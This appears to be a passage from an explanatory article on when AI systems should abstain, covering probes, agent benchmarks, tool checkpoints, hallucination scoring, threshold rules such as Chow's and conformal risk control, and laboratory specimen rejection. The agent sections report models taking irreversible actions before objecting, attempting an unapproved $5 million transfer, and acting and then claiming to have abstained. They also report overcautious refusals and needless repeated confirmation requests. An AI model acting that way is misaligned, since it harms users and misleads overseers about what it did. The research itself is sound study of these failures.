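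In one experiment, the researchers interrupted the model's reasoning at several points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the circular cases, the model replied "I don't know" at least once. When the researchers asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable, the explanations were often correct. These explanations are weaker evidence that the models had recognized the problem was unanswerable, because the researchers had told them so in the request.

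A second experiment used probes on the models' internal activity, as Ben-Levi and colleagues did for mirages:

p = σ(θ · x)

Here x is a list of numbers from inside the model at one point in its reasoning, and θ is a list of weights that the probe learns. The function σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1 that the problem is unanswerable. Liu and colleagues trained the probes on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems, and averaged the probabilities over the reasoning so far. Accuracy rose as the reasoning progressed and exceeded 80% for most models by the end, compared with 50% for guessing. So the models' internal activity contains information about whether a problem is answerable, although a probe can't show that the model uses it.

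In the proposed remedy, the probe runs after each step of reasoning. If the probability exceeds a threshold, software inserts an instruction into the model's reasoning. The instruction warns the model that information may be missing and tells it not to make assumptions and to stop if it needs a missing value. The table gives the results on 284 unanswerable and 284 answerable problems.

| Model | Abstained on unanswerable problems: before → after | Solved answerable problems: before → after |
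|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17% → 61% | 62% → 61% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21% → 74% | 70% → 67% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37% → 74% | 70% → 68% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47% → 75% | 61% → 62% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54% → 78% | 67% → 65% |

Some false alarms from the probe are acceptable because an alarm only inserts an instruction, and the model can still solve the problem. Cutting the reasoning short without that instruction made the three tested models invent answers more often than they did with no remedy. The method also requires access to the model's internal activity, which companies that sell models through a programming interface don't usually provide.

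### Which findings still hold

Most of these findings still held in autumn 2026, at least for small and medium-sized open models. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared newer reasoning models, including versions of Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1, with their ordinary counterparts. The reasoning models were still worse at abstaining relative to how well they answered, even though the prompt warned that information might be missing. Their reasoning usually identified the gap within its first quarter, so the rest was largely wasted.

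Tsvilodub and colleagues also gave 24 of the questions to people and analyzed replies from 83 of them. People spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones and were better than the reasoning models at judging them, though they made some mistakes and had seen examples of both kinds beforehand. The researchers then trained four models with a reward for stopping once the reasoning had settled whether anything was missing. This improved abstention by 14.7% on average and made the reasoning 44% shorter.

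Prompts also help. In tests by Li and Gu, the Qwen3-4B model abstained on 47% of unanswerable questions. Even when its reasoning stated that a premise was missing, it still answered more than 40% of the time. A two-sentence prompt telling it to answer if the question was answerable and abstain otherwise raised the abstention rate from 47% to 75%.

Li and Gu then trained the model to behave this way without the prompt. They had it answer the payphone question repeatedly, compared its next-token probabilities at each token with those of a copy that had the prompt, and adjusted the model to bring the two closer. After ten such updates on this single question, the model abstained on 86% of unanswerable questions, including ones about history and science. But false rejections rose from 0 to 3.2%, and correct answers to answerable questions fell from 91% to 87%.

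The choice of training question mattered greatly. Li and Gu tried six other unanswerable questions. Four worked fairly well, though less well than the payphone question, and two gave almost no improvement. Their method for predicting which questions would work ranked the payphone question 541st of 599, so a developer using it would not have picked that question. Adding the missing price to the payphone question removed the benefit, which suggests that the model had learned from the price being missing and not from the extra training.

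*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes training a model with a one-sentence cue that sets the reward for abstaining. The same model could then be more cautious about drug doses than about film trivia.

The finding that size makes little difference has held up less well. Arena, a site that compares AI models, reports results from BullshitBench, Peter Gostev's test of 100 nonsensical questions that use real technical terms. Larger models tended to do better, but which company made the model seemed to matter more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly objected to 91% of the questions, GPT-5.4 to 48%, Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37%, and DeepSeek V3.2, a very large model, to 13%. For several model families, extra reasoning again made the results worse.

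BullshitBench contains no sensible questions, so a model that objected to everything would score 100%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three judges. Even so, the score gaps between companies' models are so large that training choices probably explain much of them.

Models behave similarly on questions with images and text-only questions. In *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), three models almost never abstained under an ordinary prompt. An instruction about abstaining helped a lot, but no single model correctly handled more than 75.7% of the unanswerable questions under any prompt.

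### Testing agents with pairs of tasks

An agent is a language model that can use software tools, for instance to send emails or book flights. A wrong answer in a chat usually does harm only if someone acts on it, whereas an agent can cause harm directly. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models as agents in 42 simulated environments, using 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and either refuse the other or ask a question about it. The two tasks differ by a single change to the instruction, the tools or the simulated data.

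The change creates one of eight reasons to abstain, called triggers. The examples in the table are invented, and the last column gives the average of the 17 models' published results.

| Trigger | Example | Pairs fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Missing parameter | "Email the report", with no recipient | 51% |
| Ambiguous action | "Clear out the old files", which could mean archiving or deleting them | 39% |
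| Conflicting constraints | A 30-minute meeting with five speakers who each need ten minutes | 33% |
| High stakes | "Delete all customer records", with no sign that anyone has approved it | 36% |
| Insufficient tools | A request for a text message, when the agent can only send email | 67% |
| Tool failure | The service that checks account numbers stops responding | 56% |
| Conflicting evidence | Two databases give different birth dates for a patient | 28% |
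| Emergent risk | A file that the agent is about to publish turns out to be confidential | 55% |

An agent can detect the first five triggers from the instruction and its list of tools, but it discovers the last three only after it starts work.

The main score, paired accuracy, counts a pair only if the agent handles both tasks correctly. An agent that always acts fails the task it should refuse in each pair, and one that always refuses fails the task it should carry out, so both score zero. Average accuracy across all tasks would give both of them 50%. An agent that ignores the task and acts at random with probability p gets a pair right with probability p × (1 − p), which is at most 25%.

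Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest paired accuracy at 59.5%, followed closely by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. The average was 45.7%, and GPT-4o had the lowest score at 33.0%. Gemini correctly handled more of the tasks it should have carried out (90.5%, compared with 76.5% for Opus), while Opus correctly handled more of those it should have declined (79.0%, compared with 65.4% for Gemini). Opus would therefore suit a buyer who worries more about wrong actions than needless questions.

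On average, the models correctly handled 80.6% of the proper tasks and 59.1% of the flawed ones. If success on one were independent of success on the other, they would get both right about 48% of the time (0.806 × 0.591), close to the actual 45.7%. So knowing that a model can complete a task barely helps predict whether it will decline the flawed version.

The agents were best at declining when they lacked a tool and worst when evidence conflicted. In one task, the user wanted a briefing based on the approved 2024 draft of a policy. The file was marked 2024, but the official register listed the approved version as 2025. In 74% of the failures involving the three triggers that appear during the work, the agent had already received the warning sign from a tool and went ahead anyway. This resembles the behavior of the reasoning models that note a missing fact and then ignore it.

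The agents were no more careful when a flawed task involved changing data or sending something. They abstained correctly on 58.5% of these tasks, compared with 61.8% of flawed tasks that only asked for information.

AgentAbstain has some weaknesses. AI models generated the tasks, each agent tried each task only once, and GPT-5.4, one of the tested models, judged the replies. But three people reviewed 100 of the pairs and rated 94% to 98% of them as well designed, so bad tasks can explain only a small part of the failures. The 17 models don't include the flagships of late 2026, which may do better.

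### Abstaining after the damage

In another task, the user asks the agent to cancel a flight and book a new one, but the instructions for the new booking contradict each other. Seven models canceled the flight before pointing out the contradiction. Their final replies sound careful, but the traveler no longer has a flight. They should have checked whether the new booking was possible before canceling the old one.

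This failure is called post-hoc abstention. A test that reads only the final reply would count it as a success, so AgentAbstain also checks the log of the agent's actions. On the flawed tasks, the outcomes were:

| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent withheld the action and explained or asked | 59.9% |
| The agent went ahead without objecting | 19.7% |
| The agent withheld the action but didn't explain why | 17.8% |
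| The agent acted, then claimed to have abstained | 2.6% |

An unexplained halt does no direct damage, but the user may believe the task is finished. Post-hoc abstention, where a model abstains only after it has acted, was rare overall, but GPT-5.1 did it in about 10% of runs on flawed tasks where its actions could change something. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money.

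### Checkpoints before irreversible steps

Nobody can list everything that an open-ended request might need, but a developer can list what each tool needs. People can ask for a bonus payment in countless ways, while the payment tool always requires an employee number, an amount and a reason. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, therefore put the acceptance criteria in front of the tool. Code outside the model intercepts each call to a sensitive tool and runs three checks:

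1. **Required fields.** Has the agent supplied everything the tool needs?
2. **Authorization.** Has the user explicitly approved this action? A separate language model reads the conversation and decides.
3. **Actual state.** Does the database or server confirm what the agent believes? The code looks this up directly.

Suppose a manager types "Give Sarah a $500 bonus" at a company with two Sarahs. The first check blocks the payment and reports that the employee number and the reason are missing. Once the manager supplies them, the second check blocks the payment until the manager approves it. After the payment, the third check looks for a new entry in the ledger up to five times, half a second apart, and gives a warning if the entry doesn't appear.

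In this example, the state check runs after the payment, so it can stop the agent from reporting a payment that never happened, but it can't stop a wrong payment. For the flight, a developer should run a state check first and block the cancellation unless the airline's system shows a suitable seat on the new flight.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested the checkpoints on 144 simulated scenarios in personnel management and computer operations. The agent should stop in 120 scenarios, and in the other 24 the user had supplied and approved everything. They ran seven models with no safety policy, with a cautious prompt, and with the checkpoints. The table shows results for four of the models. Each cell gives the share of hazardous actions stopped, then the share of safe tasks completed.

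| Model | No policy | Cautious prompt | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |

The cautious prompt made Gemini safer and more useful, but it made GPT-4o almost useless because GPT-4o kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. A developer therefore can't assume that a prompt that works with one model will work with another. With checkpoints, all seven models stopped between 87.5% and 91% of hazardous actions and completed at least 75% of safe tasks.

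However, the comparison unfairly favors the checkpoints. The prompt with no safety policy told the agents "Do not delay", which encouraged them to go ahead. The checkpoint version also told agents not to ask again once the user had approved, while the version with only the cautious prompt didn't. That instruction alone could have prevented much of the needless asking.

The figures for safe tasks are also imprecise. GPT-4o's 92% is 22 of 24 tasks, so its true rate could plausibly be from about 74% to 98%. Even that range is too narrow, because many of the 24 tasks were rewordings of the same few situations.

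Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian attribute the remaining 9% to 12.5% of hazardous cases to agents that declined without calling a tool, so the checkpoints had nothing to block. If they are right, some of these cases did no harm, but they left no record of why the agent stopped.

Checkpoints also take work to maintain. Someone has to specify, for each sensitive tool, the required fields, approvals and state to check, which is manageable for ten tools but a serious burden for hundreds. The model that judges authorization can make mistakes too. And checkpoints don't catch wrong answers in plain text, because the agent gives those without calling a tool.

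### When the question is fine but the model doesn't know

A model can also fail on a complete and sensible question because it lacks the knowledge, and then asking the user for details won't help. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) measures how models without search tools behave in this situation, using 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Each question has one short answer. For example, one question is about the heating value of a type of coal coke, to one decimal place. The prompt instructs the model to answer only if it is confident and states that abstaining is better than a wrong answer.

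Let c be the number of correct answers, p the partly correct ones, i the incorrect ones and a the abstentions. The benchmark's measures are:

Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The index adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each incorrect answer, then scales the total to between −100 and 100. The hallucination rate is the share of incorrect answers among the questions the model didn't get right. Unlike selective risk, it counts abstentions in the denominator and leaves out correct answers.

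On the current page of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 leads with an accuracy of 79% and an index of 67. The index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model gets 12 of every 100 questions wrong. It abstains or is only partly right on another 9. Its hallucination rate is the share of these 21 questions that it gets wrong, which is about 57%, or anywhere from 51% to 63% given the rounding in the published figures. So a very accurate model still gives a wrong answer to most of the questions it can't answer correctly, even though the prompt tells it to abstain when unsure.

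Most answers a user of Fable 5.2 sees would still be correct. About 13% are wrong (12 of 91, if none are partly right). The table compares Fable 5.2 with two earlier models, using the same calculation. Artificial Analysis published the Fable 5.1 figures before it replaced the original questions with version 1.1, which leaves out questions that had become too easy.

| Model | Question set | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate |
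|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Original | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Original | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Version 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

Between the first two models, the share of wrong answers fell from 31% to 24%, but the hallucination rate rose from 49% to 73%. The newer model answered many more questions correctly, which left fewer in the rate's denominator, and it abstained on a smaller share of those. The remaining questions may also have been harder to identify as ones it could not answer. A buyer who compared only hallucination rates would choose the older model, which gives more wrong answers and far fewer right ones.

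A model can also decline too often. Artificial Analysis lists the lowest hallucination rate as 4%, for two versions of Gemini 4, but the tiny model LFM3-1.7B is close behind at 8%. A model that knew only 10 answers in 100 and declined the rest would have a hallucination rate of zero. The rate is therefore informative only alongside accuracy, just as selective risk is only alongside coverage.

A model may also have a low rate of wrong answers for reasons other than recognizing what it doesn't know. On *Relay-Bench* (2026), a set of difficult multi-step problems that gives no credit for abstaining, Claude Opus 4.7 gave fewer final answers than GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and only one of its answers was wrong. But on one group of problems, written in code, it stopped every time with a refusal signal that the paper attributes to overcautious security safeguards. Those safety refusals aren't evidence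 that the model could tell it didn't know the answer.

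## Setting the threshold between false rejection and silent failure

Whether a hospital measures blur, distance from the training images or a model's confidence, it has to choose a cut-off that balances false rejections against silent failures. The best cut-off depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow published the standard rule in 1970. Let p be the probability that an answer is wrong, C_e the cost of a wrong answer and C_r the cost of a rejection. Answering costs p × C_e on average, while rejecting always costs C_r. Rejecting is therefore cheaper when:

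p × C_e > C_r, or p > C_r / C_e

Suppose a wrong X-ray reading carries a loss of 100 and passing the X-ray to a radiologist carries a loss of 4. The 4 could be 2 for the radiologist's time and 2 for the radiologist's own errors, if these happen 2% of the time (0.02 × 100). The threshold is 4/100, so the system should reject any X-ray it has more than a 4% chance of misreading.

| Chance of error | Average cost of answering | Cost of rejecting | Cheaper choice |
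|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 4 | Answer |
| 3% | 3 | 4 | Answer |
| 10% | 10 | 4 | Reject |
| 30% | 30 | 4 | Reject |

Answering all four X-rays would cost 44 on average, and rejecting all four would cost 16. Following the rule costs 12.

Here the system only has to determine which side of the threshold each probability is on, not its exact value, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. The X-rays with a 10% and a 30% chance of error get the same treatment.

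Chow's rule assumes that the probabilities are calibrated. If a model reports a 3% chance of error for X-rays that it actually misreads 10% of the time, the hospital will release those readings at an average cost of 10 each, when rejecting them would have cost 4 each. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues in which the rule did poorly when the probability estimates were far off. Such errors are common in language models. *CalibraRL* (2026) tested a model that answers from retrieved documents and found an average gap of about 32 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. Many of the wrong answers had confidence above 80%.

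A developer can work around this if answers with higher scores are more likely to be correct. Using labeled cases, the developer finds the score at which about 4% of answers are wrong and sets the cut-off there, even if that score is "99.9%".

The rule also assumes that someone knows the costs. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, doubt that this is realistic in many applications, such as assigning a cost to an autopilot handing control back to the driver. Getting a cost wrong shifts the threshold by the same factor. If a wrong reading actually costs 400, the hospital should set its rejection threshold at 1% instead of 4%.

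Different errors can also have different penalties. Suppose the penalty is 100 for a missed fracture, 10 for a false alarm and still 4 for a rejection. If q is the probability of a fracture, the average penalty is 100q for answering "no fracture" and 10(1 − q) for answering "fracture". The system should answer "no fracture" when q is below 4%, answer "fracture" when q is above 60%, and reject everything in between. A single confidence cut-off can't do this, because it would treat a 90% confident "fracture" and a 90% confident "no fracture" alike.

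The simple rule gives every rejection the same cost. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) uses a cost that depends on the input. For example, a rejection might cost 4 during the day but 20 at night, when the patient has to wait until morning for a radiologist. The threshold would then be 4% during the day and 20% at night. The cost can also depend on how many other inputs the system has rejected. If the radiologist has time for 40 extra X-rays a day, the forty-first rejection costs more than the fortieth.

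### When unfit inputs are rare

A check's results also depend on what share of the inputs are unfit. Suppose a check rejects 90% of unfit inputs and 5% of fit ones, and that 40% of the unfit inputs it accepts lead to a wrong answer with no warning. The table shows what happens to 10,000 inputs.

| | 500 unfit inputs | 50 unfit inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Unfit inputs rejected | 450 | 45 |
| Fit inputs rejected | 475 | about 498 |
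| Share of rejections that are false | 51% | 92% |
| Unfit inputs accepted | 50 | 5 |
| Silent failures among them | 20 | 2 |

The check is equally good in both columns, but most rejections are false when unfit inputs are rare, as with the alarms for blood from the wrong patient.

With the earlier costs of 100 per silent failure and 4 per rejection, and ignoring the model's errors on fit inputs, the check is well worth having in the first case. Without it, 200 of the 500 unfit inputs would lead to silent failures, at a cost of 20,000. With it, the cost falls to 5,700, of which 3,700 comes from 925 rejections and 2,000 from the 20 remaining failures. In the second case, the check does more harm than good, raising the cost from 2,000 to about 2,370. The check breaks even at about 61 unfit inputs in 10,000.

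Chow's rule leads to the same conclusion. When 500 inputs are unfit, about 19% of rejected inputs would have led to silent failures, far above the 4% threshold. When only 50 are unfit, the share falls to 3.3%, which is below the threshold, so the hospital should loosen the check or release the flagged results with a comment.

If a hospital trains its technicians to take better X-rays, fewer inputs will be unfit, and a cut-off that used to be sensible will become too strict. Results from a challenge set can mislead for the same reason. If half the inputs in the set are unfit, only about 5% of this check's rejections will be false, but that share will be much higher at a hospital where one input in 200 is unfit.

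### Cut-offs with a statistical guarantee

A hospital that can't quantify the harm of an error may still be able to say how many errors it will tolerate, such as wrong answers in at most 1% of the readings it releases. It could try different cut-offs on held-out data (labeled cases not used in training) and take the loosest one with an error rate below 1%. But a cut-off can meet that limit by chance, and the more cut-offs the hospital tries, the more likely it is that at least one will.

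Geifman and El-Yaniv's method allows for both problems. Suppose the model answers m held-out cases at a given cut-off and gets k of them wrong. The method finds the error rate b that solves:

Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ (m choose j) × bʲ × (1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ

The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer errors if the true error rate is b. If the true error rate were above b, the probability of seeing so few errors would be below δ, so with a small δ, such as 5%, b serves as an upper limit. If the model makes no errors, the equation becomes (1 − b)ᵐ = δ. With 300 answers and δ = 5%, b is 1.0%.

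That calculation applies to one cut-off chosen in advance. To search 1,000 labeled cases for the best cut-off, the method tries ten cut-offs and allows each a tenth of δ, or 0.5%. The hospital then needs about 530 error-free answers, instead of 300, to support the same 1% limit.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tried this on a model that misclassified 6.5% of small photographs in ten categories. They asked for an error rate of at most 1%, with 99.9% probability. With the resulting cut-off, the model answered 79% of new photographs, and 0.92% of those answers were wrong. The limit is still valid when the confidence score is poor, but the model then has to reject more inputs to meet the target, or can't meet it at all.

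Conformal risk control is a more recent method, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, designed for many kinds of error. For wrong answers, the method chooses the loosest cut-off that satisfies:

(wrong answers released + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here n is the number of held-out cases and α is the highest tolerable rate. With 999 X-rays and a limit of 2%, the hospital can release at most 19 wrong readings. The added 1 allows for an error on the next X-ray. If that X-ray comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to be any of the 1,000 X-rays in the combined set. A cut-off that releases at most 20 wrong readings among all 1,000 therefore has at most a 2% chance of releasing one for the next patient.

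This guarantee is weaker than Geifman and El-Yaniv's because it holds only on average over many possible sets of held-out data. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on outlining growths in the gut, allowing the outline to miss at most 10% of the growth. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average missed was 9.87%, but the standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so many single splits probably went over 10%. A hospital calibrates its system on only one set, so its system may also exceed the limit.

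The method also works only for error measures that never increase as the cut-off gets stricter. The generalized risk, which is the share of all inputs that end in a released error, has this property, but selective risk can rise because a stricter cut-off can remove more right answers than wrong ones. In the example of the ten X-rays, the model's most confident reading was wrong, so selective risk rose from 11% to 100% as the cut-off tightened. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when a measure can rise in this way, the true rate can exceed the limit by almost any amount.

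A buyer should therefore find out which of the two rates a guarantee covers. At 50% coverage, a limit of 2% on the generalized risk allows 4% of the released answers to be wrong. A system can also easily meet such a limit without being useful. *Pause and Reflect* (2026), which uses conformal risk control to decide when a language model should abstain, notes that a model that always abstains would meet the limit.

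Several newer methods control selective risk directly. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes one called LEC, which can require that errors minus α times answers be at most zero on average, rather than that errors divided by answers be at most α. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) adds a second cut-off that sets how many possible answers to list for each accepted input. A doctor might then receive "fracture of the radius or the ulna" rather than a rejection.

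An overall guarantee can also hide a high error rate in one group. If the error rate is 1% for 90% of patients and 11% for the other 10%, the overall rate is 2%. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) is one attempt to control the risk within groups. This takes more labeled data because each group needs enough cases of its own.

### When the inputs change

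All these guarantees assume that new inputs come from the same source as the held-out ones. Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee requires the inputs to be independent random draws from one population. Conformal risk control requires only that they be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the held-out and new inputs is equally likely.

Suppose the hospital set its cut-off when 50 in every 10,000 X-rays were unfit, and then starts accepting X-rays from a clinic with an old portable machine. If the number of unfit X-rays rises to 500 in every 10,000, silent failures from unfit inputs rise from 2 to 20, even though the cut-off hasn't changed and the original calculation was correct. None of the 1,000 X-rays in the hospital's calculation came from such a machine, so X-rays from the portable machine can't be treated as more samples from the same population.

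Less obvious changes have the same effect. The hospital may have labels only for patients who came back for a second scan, and these patients are not typical. A system that abstains can also change its own inputs. If a chatbot declines a question, the user may reword it until the chatbot answers, and the held-out data probably contained no questions reworded in this way. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their method to some kinds of change, but the hospital would need to know how the new inputs differ from the old ones. Any change in the model, the equipment or the people who send the inputs calls for a new cut-off, chosen with fresh labeled cases.

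### Scoring rules set a threshold too

Developers of language models often set a threshold without meaning to, through the way they score tests. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and an abstention scores 0. If a model has a probability t of being right, its average score for answering is t − L(1 − t). This is above zero when:

t > L / (1 + L)

This is Chow's rule in another form. An abstention scores 1 point less than a right answer, and a wrong answer scores 1 + L points less, so the ratio of the two deductions is 1/(1 + L).

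| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 24 | 96% |

Plain accuracy rewards every guess with any chance of being right. The AA-Omniscience benchmark uses a penalty of 1, so answering raises a model's expected score only if its chance of being right is above 50%. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, and Jackson and colleagues note that a model that declined every question would have come fourth. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses a penalty of 4 to test products that answer from a company's documents. It doesn't tell the products about the penalty, because it aims to measure how they behave as sold. The X-ray hospital's costs of 100 and 4 would call for a penalty of 24, far harsher than any of these.

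### Do accuracy tests teach models to guess?

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that scoring by accuracy is a main reason language models still state falsehoods with confidence. A model first learns to imitate a large body of text, and some facts in that text, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern it could learn. They show that, under simplified conditions, a model trained on text in which 20% of birthdays appear only once will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know" instead, but developers choose models and training methods by benchmark scores, and most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. Of ten popular benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the other gave little.

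A revised version appeared in *Nature* in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. It compares two OpenAI models on 4,326 short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. The last row below can be calculated from the other rows.

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 20.6% | 16.0% |
| Wrong | 76.8% | 20.8% |
| No answer | 2.6% | 63.2% |
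| Score with a penalty of 1 | −56.2 | −4.8 |

o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers as the other model. A penalty above about 0.08 points per wrong answer would reverse the ranking.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question itself, for example by telling the model that it loses 3 points for an error and should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. They want this done in the mainstream benchmarks that developers already compete on, since few people pay attention to separate tests of hallucination. A comparison of GPT-5-mini and o4-mini shows why stating the rule could help. GPT-5-mini had trailed o4-mini because it was more cautious, but when the instructions told both models to make their best guess, it got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%.

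They also tested whether such a rule would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard, in which the model answers each question twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Without a stated rule, the safeguard cut GPT-5's errors but also lowered its accuracy from 49% to 42%. It lowered the accuracy of Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 too. With the rule stated, the safeguard raised the scores of all four models at every penalty, including zero. The gain at zero penalty is less impressive than it sounds, because in that case the safeguard picked the better of the two answers and never abstained.

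The same experiment showed that stating a threshold doesn't make a model keep to it. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero with penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by declining every question.

Training may help. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) describes training a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to follow an accuracy target given in the prompt. It traces the failure of an earlier attempt by other researchers to a step that adjusts the rewards. That step takes several responses to the same question, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. If half the responses are right and half wrong, a penalty of 1 gives rewards of 1 and −1, which the adjustment leaves unchanged. A penalty of 9 gives rewards of 1 and −9, with an average of −4 and a standard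 deviation of 5, so they also become 1 and −1. The model therefore could not learn that a higher target meant a larger penalty for errors.

He and colleagues removed the division and scaled down the largest penalties to keep the training stable. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model had learned to respond to the target, but its accuracy fell well short of the 90% target.

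Critics have replied that the benchmarks are only part of the problem. Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, a republished commentary, argues that users would leave a chatbot that answered "I don't know" to 30% of their questions, and that estimating confidence takes too much computation for a free consumer product. The 30% is weakly supported. The commentary derives it from the paper's analysis, but the paper's 20% is a hypothetical figure about birthdays, not an estimate of what people ask. The commentary also calls hallucinations mathematically inevitable, which OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* rejects, arguing that a model can abstain when it is uncertain. The commercial argument is stronger, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes a related one. Developers also train models on human ratings, and new benchmarks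 wouldn't change raters' frequent preference for a fluent, confident answer over a hedged one.

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much more strongly ten small and medium-sized open models leaned towards answering than towards abstaining, just before they wrote the first word of a reply. This measure separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.81, but the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable ones. Some components in the earlier layers pushed towards an answer, and later ones pushed back too weakly.

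These findings are compatible with Kalai and colleagues' argument, since training that rewards guessing could leave the push towards abstaining too weak. The earlier result from Kirichenko and colleagues, that Tülu 3 abstained less after training that rewarded only verifiably correct answers, is also compatible with it. But nobody has yet shown how much hallucination would fall if the major benchmarks changed their scoring. Kalai and colleagues also point out that ordinary users rarely state a threshold, so a model has to judge how serious an error would be without being told.

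### Who bears each cost

Chow's rule adds up the losses from rejections and errors as if one person bore them all. The operator of an AI system sees every rejection, because each one takes up staff time or brings a complaint. A silent failure mostly harms someone else, who may never learn of it. *New sources of inaccuracy* mentions that Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition system, invented passages in transcripts of medical conversations. A patient is unlikely to notice such a passage, and a doctor who reads it months later may have no reason to doubt it.

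This can distort the threshold even if everyone means well. Suppose the hospital hears about only one silent failure in ten and estimates the cost of a wrong reading from the cases it knows. That cost then seems to average 10 instead of 100, and the threshold rises from 4% to 40%. With 500 unfit inputs in 10,000, the manager would see up to 475 complaints about false rejections and two about wrong readings, so loosening the check would look like the obvious improvement.

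An operator that could be sued over a wrong answer, but not over a delay, has a reason to reject too much. In the Evans syndrome case, the analyzer's blocking rule protected the laboratory from reporting a doubtful potassium result, but the patient suffered the consequences of late dialysis. A company with a consumer chatbot has the opposite incentive, because it loses customers when the chatbot abstains, while the customers suffer most of the harm from its errors.

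For these reasons, the people who run a system shouldn't decide alone how much weight to give false rejections and silent failures. A hospital could have doctors and patient representatives agree on the two weights in writing before anyone sees how many rejections those weights would produce. The hospital also has to look for silent failures, since complaints won't reveal most of them. A small review may miss them too. In the example with 500 unfit inputs, a random sample of 300 of the 9,075 accepted inputs would contain none of the 20 silent failures about half the time.

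## What to do with a rejected input

When a laboratory rejects a blood sample, a doctor is still waiting for the result. *Specimen rejection* (Paxton, 2012) describes a College of American Pathologists study of what happened after rejections at 78 institutions. Each institution tracked its blood and urine specimens for six weeks or until it had found 80 rejections. Together they received 2,054,702 specimens and rejected 4,783, or 0.23%.

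The median delay was 65 minutes overall, nearly an hour for urgent tests and 90 minutes for routine ones. Drawing blood again can also cause bruising or, occasionally, nerve pain that lasts for months, and the blood loss makes a very sick patient more likely to need a transfusion. A new urine sample may require a catheter, which can cause an infection.

For 21% of the rejected specimens, or about 1,000, no replacement arrived within six hours, and the study counted these tests as abandoned. Some were probably done later, when staff next drew blood on the ward. Others may not have mattered much, since a doctor who has ordered a blood count for every morning can often wait for the next one. The 21% therefore doesn't measure the share of patients who were harmed.

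Doctors and nurses abandoned more tests when the laboratory didn't ask for a new specimen. Laboratories that ask may be better organized in other ways too, but asking takes almost no effort, so an AI system that rejects an input should ask for a new one. The request should be specific, such as "Please take the side view again", because a user who reads only "Image could not be processed" has to work out what to do next.

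### Letting users correct an input

In the same study, 45% of institutions let a doctor or nurse correct the label on a blood specimen instead of drawing new blood. But 39% of the relabeled specimens were from the wrong patient. Only 7.6% of all rejections concerned labels, so the 39% is probably based on fewer than 400 specimens, but even a much lower rate would be alarming. Relabeling also didn't save significant time.

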